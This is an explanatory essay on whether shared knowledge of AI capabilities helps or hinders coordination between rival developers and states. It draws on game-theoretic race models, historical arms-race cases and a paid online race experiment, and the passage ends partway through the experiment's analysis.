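# How public and policymaker understanding of AI capabilities affects coordination on AI risk

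## What shared understanding means and why it might help or harm coordination

Many proposals for managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), such as a treaty between rival states, an industry-wide testing standard, or a pause in development, work only if several parties adopt them together. Whether the parties do so depends partly on their beliefs about AI capabilities (what AI systems can do, as shown by tests or real use) and about how far and how fast those capabilities will grow. Parties have a shared understanding when they hold roughly the same accurate beliefs on these points. Policy writers disagree about its effects, with some expecting rivals who see the same danger to cooperate and others expecting rivals who see how powerful AI is to race harder.

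Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, are cautiously hopeful that shared understanding can help coordination. They call shared scientific understanding a necessary precondition for past progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though no guarantee of cooperation, and they want international scientific assessments to build it for AI. They acknowledge that AI is a harder case than climate because its effects are more difficult to measure and closer to national strategic interests. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further. They argue that a race to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all relevant domains, would gravely endanger every participant. Once political leaders commonly understood this, they argue, the prospect of conflict might be enough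 to enforce restraint.

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, starts from a similar forecast but recommends the opposite policy. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival is at stake. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to "wake from its slumber" and, by 2027 or 2028, to have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In this account, a government that wakes up to the importance of superintelligence joins the race to build it. Aschenbrenner also warns that a failure to manage superintelligence could easily be catastrophic, so ignorance of the danger does not explain the position.

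Officials have used similar language. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues oppose racing and worry that China, which does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold.

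Katzke and Futerman concede the most serious objection to the view that shared understanding helps coordination, which is that a state unaware of what superintelligence could do for its military position would have no motive to race for it. They reply that a state that followed the reasoning through would also see that a race would bring war with a rival that fears permanent defeat, loss of control over the system, and a concentration of power at home that liberal democracy might not survive. This reply requires governments to understand the whole argument. A government that has heard only about the military advantage has a reason to hurry and no reason to stop, and the advantage is probably easier to explain than the dangers.

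*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace of development and a faster, riskier one. If the United States and China both judge that the gain from being first outweighs the risk, each has reason to accelerate. If both judge that the risk of catastrophe outweighs the gain, cooperation becomes possible. The two governments agree in either case, so shared understanding can help or harm coordination depending on what they agree about.

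### Position, danger and restraint

The phrase "understanding AI" is too broad, because a party can understand its position relative to rivals, the danger of the technology, or whether its rivals are holding back. A government may be right about one of these and badly wrong about the others.

A party's position, meaning how far ahead or behind it is, is hard to see. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and tests of capability are imprecise. Two governments may read the same balance of power differently and enter a confrontation each expecting to win. Outsiders who judge by public products will also underestimate the leading developers. As of December 2026, the strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026)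 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents do real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Yet Axios (November 2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones.

Even accurate knowledge of who is ahead does not settle how much a lead is worth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against Racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead brings dominance. In their illustration, a country at capability level 30 might be able to overpower a rival at level 15 but not one just a step behind. A well-resourced state could also close the gap by stealing the leader's model. In some formal race models, knowing too much about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely.

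Danger here means harm that would also reach the developer. The main example is loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) treat loss of control as a shared harm, because it would affect both the state that built the system and its rival. They add that governments act on the danger they perceive, regardless of its actual level.

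A stronger belief in superintelligence may make a government safer in some respects but not others. Rendall and colleagues observe that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will underestimate the risk of AI escaping control, but are also less likely to attack a rival's AI program out of fear of falling behind. If the same policymakers came to take superintelligence seriously, they would gain a reason for both caution and a preventive strike, because they would expect AI to cause worse accidents and give the leading country a greater advantage.

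Whether rivals are holding back from a race is a factual question, and governments can get it wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way, because governments had invested relatively little in the most advanced systems, talent still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers released many frontier models openly. A year later, Rendall and colleagues still saw less secrecy and looser technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and noted that the US government had repeatedly relaxed its limits on chip sales to China. These signs are indirect, and a secret program would leave fewer of them. A government that wrongly believes its rival is racing may start to race, which gives the rival a reason to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the case for racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy in this way.

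### Companies, countries and states

Coordination means that parties adjust their actions in response to one another, through laws, treaties, company agreements or mutual restraint. It can happen between companies, within a country or between states, and the people who would need to understand AI differ at each level.

AI companies risk a race to the bottom on safety, in which each developer cuts precautions because a competitor might. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) presents trust as part of the remedy, because cooperation becomes easier as a company grows more confident that others will reciprocate. Executives and engineers are the relevant audience here, and they know the technology well but may know little about a competitor's unreleased work.

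Within a country, coordination depends on legislators, agencies and voters, and it is slow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that democratic lawmaking takes time and ideally rests on wide deliberation, while a race rewards secrecy and so denies the public the information it needs to deliberate. Roussel and colleagues describe domestic politics as a set of "nested games" inside the game between nations. The party in power in Washington is also trying to win the next presidential election, and its short-term choices may conflict with the country's long-term interest. Convincing a president of the danger is therefore not enough to change the country's policy.

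No higher authority can bind states, so they depend on treaties or matched restraint, and usually on verification, which means checking that others are keeping to an agreement. Governments' beliefs about one another also affect domestic politics. For example, a belief about the Chinese government can help defeat an AI safety bill in Congress. Rendall and colleagues report that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

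### Why common knowledge matters more in some races than in others

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, helps show when knowledge of a rival changes behavior. Its basic tool is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who like different coffee shops but care more about being together. In a numerical version of the example, the friends, Ana and Ben, each get a payoff of 3 for meeting at their preferred shop, 2 for meeting at the other, 1 for sitting alone at their preferred shop and 0 for sitting alone at the other. Each cell gives Ana's payoff, then Ben's.

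| | Ben goes to Ana's favorite | Ben goes to Ben's favorite |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana goes to Ana's favorite** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Ana goes to Ben's favorite** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both outcomes in which the friends meet are Nash equilibria, since either friend would end up alone and worse off by leaving. We can use the concept to identify which outcomes would last, but not to predict which one the friends will reach.

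In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed the game at RAND in 1950. Its name comes from a story of two suspects, questioned separately, who each gain by betraying the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following payoffs, with side A's listed first, before lowering the reward for racing alone later in their argument.

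| | Side B holds back | Side B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Side A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Side A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both held back.

In a trust game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. Writers also call it a trust dilemma, a stag hunt or a coordination game. Katzke and Futerman think it fits superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does, and give it these payoffs:

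| | Side B holds back | Side B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Side A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Side A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing alone now brings 2, less than the 10 from mutual restraint, so mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a side that expects the other to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

The two games differ in how much a side's expectations matter. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, holding back is worth 3*p* to A on average and racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Racing is better by 1 at every value of *p*, so no news about B's intentions can change A's choice. With the trust game payoffs, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is better whenever *p* exceeds one ninth, about 11 percent. This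 threshold depends on how much the sides gain from mutual restraint. If the payoff of 10 were 3, *p* would have to exceed one half. Katzke and Futerman conclude that if a race is dangerous enough, verification can support an agreement even when it is far from perfect.

It also matters that both sides see the danger. Suppose A has the trust game payoffs while B, less worried, has those of the prisoner's dilemma. B will race whatever A does. A knows this and prefers a payoff of 1 to 0, so it races too, despite understanding the danger better.

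Two governments that both understand the danger can still race if neither is sure enough that the other will hold back. In one version of the trust game, A holds back only if it puts the probability *p* that B will hold back above one half. Suppose A is only 60 percent sure that B understands the danger, and thinks that B, even if it does, is only 60 percent likely to hold back because B has doubts about A. A then puts *p* at 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6) and races.

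A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A joint public statement might create common knowledge, but two secret briefings with identical contents do not. Abraham and colleagues argue that two countries whose incentives favor cooperation still need ways to share information, establish common knowledge and verify each other's promises. Common knowledge of the danger removes each side's worry that the other has failed to see the benefits of restraint. It does not by itself select the better equilibrium, because each side must still expect the other to choose restraint.

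*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that a treaty in a trust game strictly speaking needs no enforcement once each side is sure the other will comply, though getting that assurance is hard. In a one-time prisoner's dilemma, such assurance doesn't help, and an agreement would need penalties large enough to change the payoffs. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* points out that when the same parties interact repeatedly, the threat of retaliation and the promise of reciprocity can make a prisoner's dilemma resemble a trust game. Abraham and colleagues give two reasons for caution about relying on this for AGI. Retaliation works only if a country can detect that its rival has defected, and the arrival of AGI would end the game, leaving no later round in which to retaliate.

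## How knowing a rival's progress changes the risk of a race

A party can learn where it stands in a race from published test results, inspections or spies. The model that started this line of research appeared in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which was published in AI & Society in 2016. In that model, disaster generally becomes more likely as teams learn about their own capabilities and those of their rivals, even though a team that is well ahead can be more careful and one that is hopelessly behind can give up. The paper calls this an information hazard, a harm that comes from true information becoming known. In later models, the effect holds under narrower conditions.

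### Trading safety for speed

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *x*, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is *x* − *s*, since precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

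A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins and that rival's AI works. Here *e* is enmity, the amount a team loses when a rival wins safely instead of it. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out higher values, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

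The upper limit on capability, µ, sets how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. If µ is 0.5, that point outweighs any possible difference in capability, so a weak team that takes no precautions can beat a strong, careful one. If µ is 10, dropping precautions rarely changes the order of finish.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium in three situations. With no information, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. With private information, each team knows only its own. With public information, every team knows everyone's.

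### How much safety each team chooses

With no information, all teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* and losing to a rival is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε*es*/µ. But the cut also makes disaster more likely by ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*). If that value exceeds 1, they choose full safety.

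With private information, each team knows only its own capability and can set its safety level accordingly. More capable teams end up with higher scores, so a team with capability *x* wins when all its rivals are less capable, which has probability (*x*/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Balancing the benefit of more safety against the lower chance of winning at each value of *x* gives the condition *e*(*n* − 1)*s* = *x*(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is linear, *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or *x*/(*e* + 1) with two teams. More capable teams therefore choose more safety because they expect to win anyway, while weaker teams take more risk.

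With public information, only the two most capable teams matter. If the gap between them is Δ and the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ to overtake. Winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the fraction of the value the follower loses because the leader won instead. The leader chooses the highest safety at which the follower gains nothing by overtaking, which is *s* = Δ/*e*. For example, if *e* is 0.5 and the gap is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4. The follower could then win only with a safety below 0.2, which is worth less to it than the 0.2 it gets by losing. Once the gap is as large as *e*, the leader can choose full safety.

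If *s* is the winner's level of safety, the disaster risk is the average of 1 − *s* over all possible winners. The formulas change once some or all winners reach full safety.

| Information | Winner's safety, up to 1 | Disaster risk for small µ | Disaster risk for larger µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*), if µ < *en* | 0 |
| Private | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*µ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)], if µ < *en* − *e* + 1 | (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)µⁿ] |
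| Public | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)], if µ < *e* | 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ] |

### Two races with different answers

In a race between two bitter rivals where capability matters a good deal (*e* = 1 and µ = 2), each added piece of information increases the risk. With no information, µ/(*en*) equals 1, so both teams choose full safety and the risk is 0. With private information, the risk is 2²/(3 × 2²), or 0.33. With public information, it is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 0.42.

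When two rivals are less hostile (*e* = 0.5) and cutting corners helps a team win (µ = 0.5), both choose a safety level of 0.5 if they have no information, so the risk is 0.50. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 1 − 1/4.5, or 0.78. If both teams' capabilities are public, the risk is 1 − 0.5/1.5, or 0.67. The risk is still lowest with no information, but teams that know only their own capability would now be safer if they could also see their rival's.

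| Two teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

In both races, risk rises most when teams learn their own capability. Between bitter rivals, this knowledge adds 33 percentage points to the risk, and knowing the rival's capability adds only 8 more. Disclosure policy can affect only the increase that comes from knowing about rivals, because governments cannot stop developers from knowing how good their own systems are.

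Adding teams usually raises the risk and shrinks the effect of information. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the first race become 0.60, 0.67 and 0.67. But adding teams lowers the risk when information is private and µ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five.

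### Why public knowledge is sometimes safer

When teams don't know each other's capabilities, the danger is that a weak team will win, because weak teams take bigger risks. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from a close second-place team, because the leader then cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

In the second race, the winner's capability averages two thirds of µ, or 0.33, so average safety under private information is 0.33/1.5, or 0.22. The gap between the teams averages one third of µ, or 0.17, so average safety under public information is 0.17/0.5, or 0.33. Public information helps here because enmity is low. A follower that can see it is behind, and does not much mind losing, has little reason to gamble, so the leader can take more precautions. Without that information, the follower would not know that the gamble was pointless. For two teams and any µ up to *e*, the formulas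 make public information safer than private whenever *e* is below 1, and equally safe when *e* is exactly 1.

Public knowledge is safer than private information when µ is small, but this reverses as µ grows. Under private information, a disaster requires both teams to draw a capability below *e* + 1, and the probability of that is inversely proportional to the square of µ. Under public information, a disaster requires only that their capabilities be within *e* of each other, which has a probability roughly inversely proportional to µ. Doubling a large µ therefore cuts the private risk to a quarter but the public risk only to about half. At *e* = 0.5, the two risks are equal when µ is about 1.67, and public knowledge is more dangerous above that value.

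Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share information when enmity and the importance of capability are both low, and otherwise keep it secret. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams would need to agree to leave the race.

### When a small lead does not guarantee victory

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. That makes close races extremely dangerous, because a sliver of safety can decide the outcome. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model for two states but add luck. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

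exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

This is a logistic function, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 50 percent of the time at *m* = 0, 55 percent at *m* = 1, 77 percent at *m* = 6 and 98 percent at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model reduces to that of Armstrong and colleagues.

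Decisiveness depends on how well researchers understand the path to the technology. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the same work, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) suggest that a race to powerful AI would be highly decisive if developers could get there by running known methods on more computing power. It would be less decisive if they still had to search for the right algorithm, since a weaker team might find it first by luck.

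The published article uses the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for American officials to forecast how long a bomb would take. Spending on the bomb then rose to 0.4 percent of US GDP by 1944. In 1945 the United States went ahead with the Trinity test, although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

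Emery-Xu and colleagues find that telling states about each other's capabilities has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut precautions steeply to get ahead. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness (*m*). In their main simulation, with µ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, private information is more dangerous when *m* is below about 6, and public information is more dangerous above that. At very low *m*, states take no risks, because giving up safety barely improves their chance of winning.

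Luck increases caution most among states that know they are equally capable. If two states have the same known capability, a small cut ε in safety raises a state's chance of winning by *m*ε/4, where *m* is smaller when luck matters more. Weighing this gain against the added risk, as before, gives a safety level of 2/(*em*). With *e* at 0.9, that is 0.11 when *m* is 20, 0.37 when *m* is 6 and 0.74 when *m* is 3. When states' capabilities are private, caution increases more slowly with luck. A weak state does not know how far behind it is, so it keeps gambling on low safety, and the gamble succeeds more often when luck matters more.

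In this example, decisiveness affects safety more than whether information is public or private. The 2022 draft gives average safety levels at *m* = 4 of 0.69 with public information and 0.64 with private. At *m* = 7 they are 0.53 and 0.55. (The draft prints an enmity of 0.2 beside these numbers, but they fit only the 0.9 used in its figure.) Moving from *m* = 4 to *m* = 7 lowers safety by between 8 and 16 points, while the information hazard at *m* = 7 is between 2 and 3 points. The hazard also vanishes at the extreme of decisiveness in this example. For the same µ and *e*, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a disaster risk of about 0.495 with either kind of information.

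Emery-Xu and colleagues also state that when *m* is infinite, public information is more dangerous than private if µ > [(*e* + 1)³ + *e*²]/(3*e*). The cube seems to be a mistake for a square. For two teams and µ of at least *e* + 1, the disaster risk in the original model is (*e* + 1)²/(3µ²) with private information and *e*/µ − *e*²/(3µ²) with public, so public information is more dangerous when µ > [(*e* + 1)² + *e*²]/(3*e*). In the race with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is 0.42 with public information and 0.33 with private. That is consistent with the squared condition, which gives a threshold of 1.67, but not with the printed one, which gives 3. An August 2023 manuscript by Emery-Xu and colleagues has the same cube. The mistake does not affect the finding about decisiveness, which comes from simulations that do not use this condition.

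Their other change lets the loser's precautions, as well as the winner's, affect the risk of disaster. This makes the race more dangerous whatever the states know, because each state bears the burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit. When both states' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, states with no information choose 55 percent of the safety they would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless full safety is already their best choice.

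### The missile gap as a test

Emery-Xu and colleagues match their results to four historical cases, which they sort by whether capabilities were private or public and by how far the laggard trailed the leader.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | South Africa's nuclear program: low risk | US–Soviet missile race: high risk |
| **Public information** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

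Secrecy appears to have done the most harm in the missile race. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet leaders hoped that the United States would see the gap as hopeless and back down. Instead, the United States rapidly built more missiles. In 1961 US officials learned that the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race.

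The timing is evidence against this reading. If ignorance of Soviet capabilities drove the build-up, learning the true figures should have slowed it, but more than 95 percent of the American missiles came after US officials knew those figures. Some were presumably on order by then, but a government that knew it led by ten to one could have cancelled them.

The case also fits the model poorly. In the model, a state with private information knows its own capability and has accurate expectations about the possible range of its rival's. The United States had a false belief about its rival, which that rival had encouraged. Competing to have more missiles is also different from competing to master a technology first, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note at the start of their article. Finally, the model is meant to explain why states neglect precautions, and a large arsenal is not evidence that its builders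 did so.

In the 2023 manuscript, Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote that Soviet leaders knew they were ahead and therefore went more slowly. That claim is hard to reconcile with a count of 40 to 4, and the journal version dropped it. The episode does show that a false belief about a rival can help start a build-up, and that correcting the belief may come too late to stop it.

The space race is a better example of a visible, narrow lead producing haste. The United States had felt little urgency about its satellite program until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower then made the program a priority. An American launch attempt failed in December, and another succeeded in January. But Sputnik went up in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, on a rocket that the Soviet Union had developed as an intercontinental missile. The same American officials were reacting to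 both, so it is hard to treat Sputnik as public information about a small gap and the boast as private information about a large one.

### Laggards who can see that they are behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, finds that a wide gap that everyone can see can be the most dangerous position, whereas in the models so far it makes the race safer. In its model, two states race over many rounds, and each can always see how much the other knows. Knowledge has three levels, and in each round each state has a fixed chance of moving up one. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster lowers each state's utility by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's by *e*, which again represents enmity and is less than 1.

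In one example, a state that deploys at the limit of its knowledge runs an 11 percent risk of disaster, and a state that deploys one level below that limit runs a 1 percent risk. A state that reaches the top level can deploy with no risk. The laggard, still at the bottom level, can deploy only at an 11 percent risk. If it catches up to a leader at the middle level, it can deploy an equally powerful system at a risk of 1 percent instead of 11.

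When enmity between the states is high and the early version of the AI built by the state that is behind has a reasonable chance of success, that state gambles on it. Catching up then lowers the shared risk. When enmity is moderate, or the early version is too weak to be worth trying, the state that is behind waits. In that case, catching up raises the shared risk because both states then deploy.

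If enmity (*e*) is low enough, neither state takes a risk. When two states tied at the middle level both wait for the safe version, each has an equal chance of winning, so each expects to lose *e*/2. Deploying the weaker version early is worthwhile only if *e*/2, multiplied by the chance that the attempt ends the race, exceeds the 1 percent risk of disaster. If the attempt would end the race one time in five, both states wait as long as enmity is no higher than 0.1.

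These results differ from those of Armstrong and colleagues because the two models treat knowledge differently. In the earlier model, a team that is ahead in capability can use its lead to take precautions, and a close rival is dangerous because it shrinks that lead. In Stafford and colleagues' model, knowledge makes the same technology safer to use. A state that is level with its rival has a fair chance of reaching the safe version first, so it has more to gain from waiting than a state that has fallen behind.

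Sharing knowledge about safety can also backfire. In another example, with enmity at 0.3, Stafford and colleagues vary the risk of deploying the most powerful version available. When that risk is above about 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys while one is behind, and both use the weaker version once they are level. When safety research brings the risk below about 17 percent, the only equilibrium has both states deploying their most powerful version at every stage. Each use of the technology is then safer, but the race as a whole can be more likely to end in disaster. Further safety improvements reduce the overall risk, because the states are already deploying as recklessly as they can. States with higher enmity reach that point sooner, so safety research is more likely to benefit bitter rivals than mild ones.

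### How well the assumptions fit AI

In the original model, a race is safest when teams do not know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this was close to the real situation, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers now test their own systems constantly, so that situation is no longer available. The remaining choice is between keeping information about capability private and making it public, and the models disagree most about this choice.

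AI developers have not always behaved as the original model implies. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observed that leading AI laboratories regularly published their capabilities and still invested significantly in safety. They attributed this to uncertainty about the path ahead, which makes cutting corners a poor bet even for close rivals. Low enmity between the laboratories would explain it equally well. The observation is also dated, because Axios has reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models, which makes their race closer to one with private information than their public test scores suggest.

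No one has measured *m*, how decisive the race is. If progress requires only more computing power applied to known methods, the leader's advantage should be fairly reliable, which suggests a high *m*. If the leader's models are easy to steal, or an unexpected discovery could put a rival ahead, *m* is lower. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both states know *m*, but they point out that a state may cut corners just because it believes its rival thinks the race is decisive. They warn that hype about rapid and certain progress could raise the risk in this way. Their example, in 2023, was the excitement over large language models, and they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress since then has made that a poor example of hype, but confident forecasts can make states behave more dangerously even when the forecasts are right.

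The model's weakest assumption is probably that capabilities are fixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend it by arguing that technology races are too short for states to raise their budgets much. But the competition over AI has already lasted for years, and a company or government that learns it is behind can buy more chips, hire more researchers or steal a rival's work. News of a wide gap might therefore lead a laggard to invest more, whereas in the model it gives up. Disclosure can also change capabilities directly, because a developer that shows what its system can do often reveals something about how the system was made. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. Stafford and colleagues expect that if great powers could no longer keep secrets from each other, laggards that had been too weak to compete would become able to compete,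 and the risk might rise sharply.

Developers also choose their safety level repeatedly, since each new release gives them a chance to change their precautions after seeing what others have done. This can increase the risk if every cut in precautions provokes another, but it can also let rivals reciprocate each other's precautions, which a model with a single choice rules out.

Rivals do not know each other's enmity either, and misjudging it can raise the risk of disaster even when both sides know exactly who is ahead. With public information, the leader discourages the follower by setting its safety at Δ/*e*, where Δ is the gap between them and *e* is the follower's enmity. Suppose the gap is 0.3 and the follower's enmity is 0.45. A leader that knew this would choose a safety of 0.67, leaving a 33 percent risk of disaster. A leader that wrongly put the follower's enmity at 0.9 would choose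 a safety of 0.33, and the risk would double to 67 percent.

Finally, making a system safer does not always slow its developer down. Work that makes a system follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful, so a developer that does it gives up less than *x* − *s* implies. Other precautions, such as delaying a release for further testing, do fit the formula. The models also assume that teams know how much safety their precautions provide. Emery and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote to the 2022 draft, suggesting that the value of safety research may be uncertain when the path to AI is uncertain. A developer could then choose what it believed was a safety level of 0.9 and be badly wrong, even if it knew every rival's position.

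## What people do when they can see a rival's progress

In the race models, each party calculates its best level of safety from what it knows. Real people might instead copy a rival or pay little attention to the odds. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid pairs of strangers to play such a race online. Policy researchers have also run simulated AI crises with serving and former officials. These simulations are less controlled but involve people closer to real decisions.

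### A race between paid strangers

In the experiment, two players each ran an imaginary company. In every round, they chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it would last nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

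Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points in each round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. But players who had won or tied, and only those players, could suffer a setback at the end and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

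The table gives average earnings, in points, for players who make the same choice in every round. These payoffs show what a sensible player might do.

| Player's plan | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 |

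When the maximum risk of a setback is 10 percent, Unsafe is the better plan whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, it is better to match the rival, as in a trust game. But players could change course during the race, and even the smallest lead won the whole prize. Against a rival who is always Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds finishes half a step ahead, with only a 10 percent risk of a setback even when the maximum is 90 percent. Unconditional safety is therefore never an equilibrium in this game.

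### The planned tests failed

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict their behavior in the race. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, although the samples are small enough that the true rates could differ by roughly six percentage points in either direction.

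The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing how people played the other two. Players in that version chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from each of the other versions is barely significant (*p* = 0.049), and it loses significance in regressions that adjust for players' backgrounds. (A figure caption in the paper reverses the direction of the difference.) The three versions also ran on different dates with different mixes of players. South Africans made up 69 percent of players in the 10 percent version, 23 percent in the 60 percent version and 43 percent in the 90 percent version. This weakens any comparison between risk levels, including the one between 60 and 90 percent, which found no difference.

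### Reacting to a rival's last move

Fernández Domingos and Han then used logistic regression to look for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that 338 players made from the second round on. This method estimates how each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe choice (the probability of Unsafe divided by the probability of Safe).

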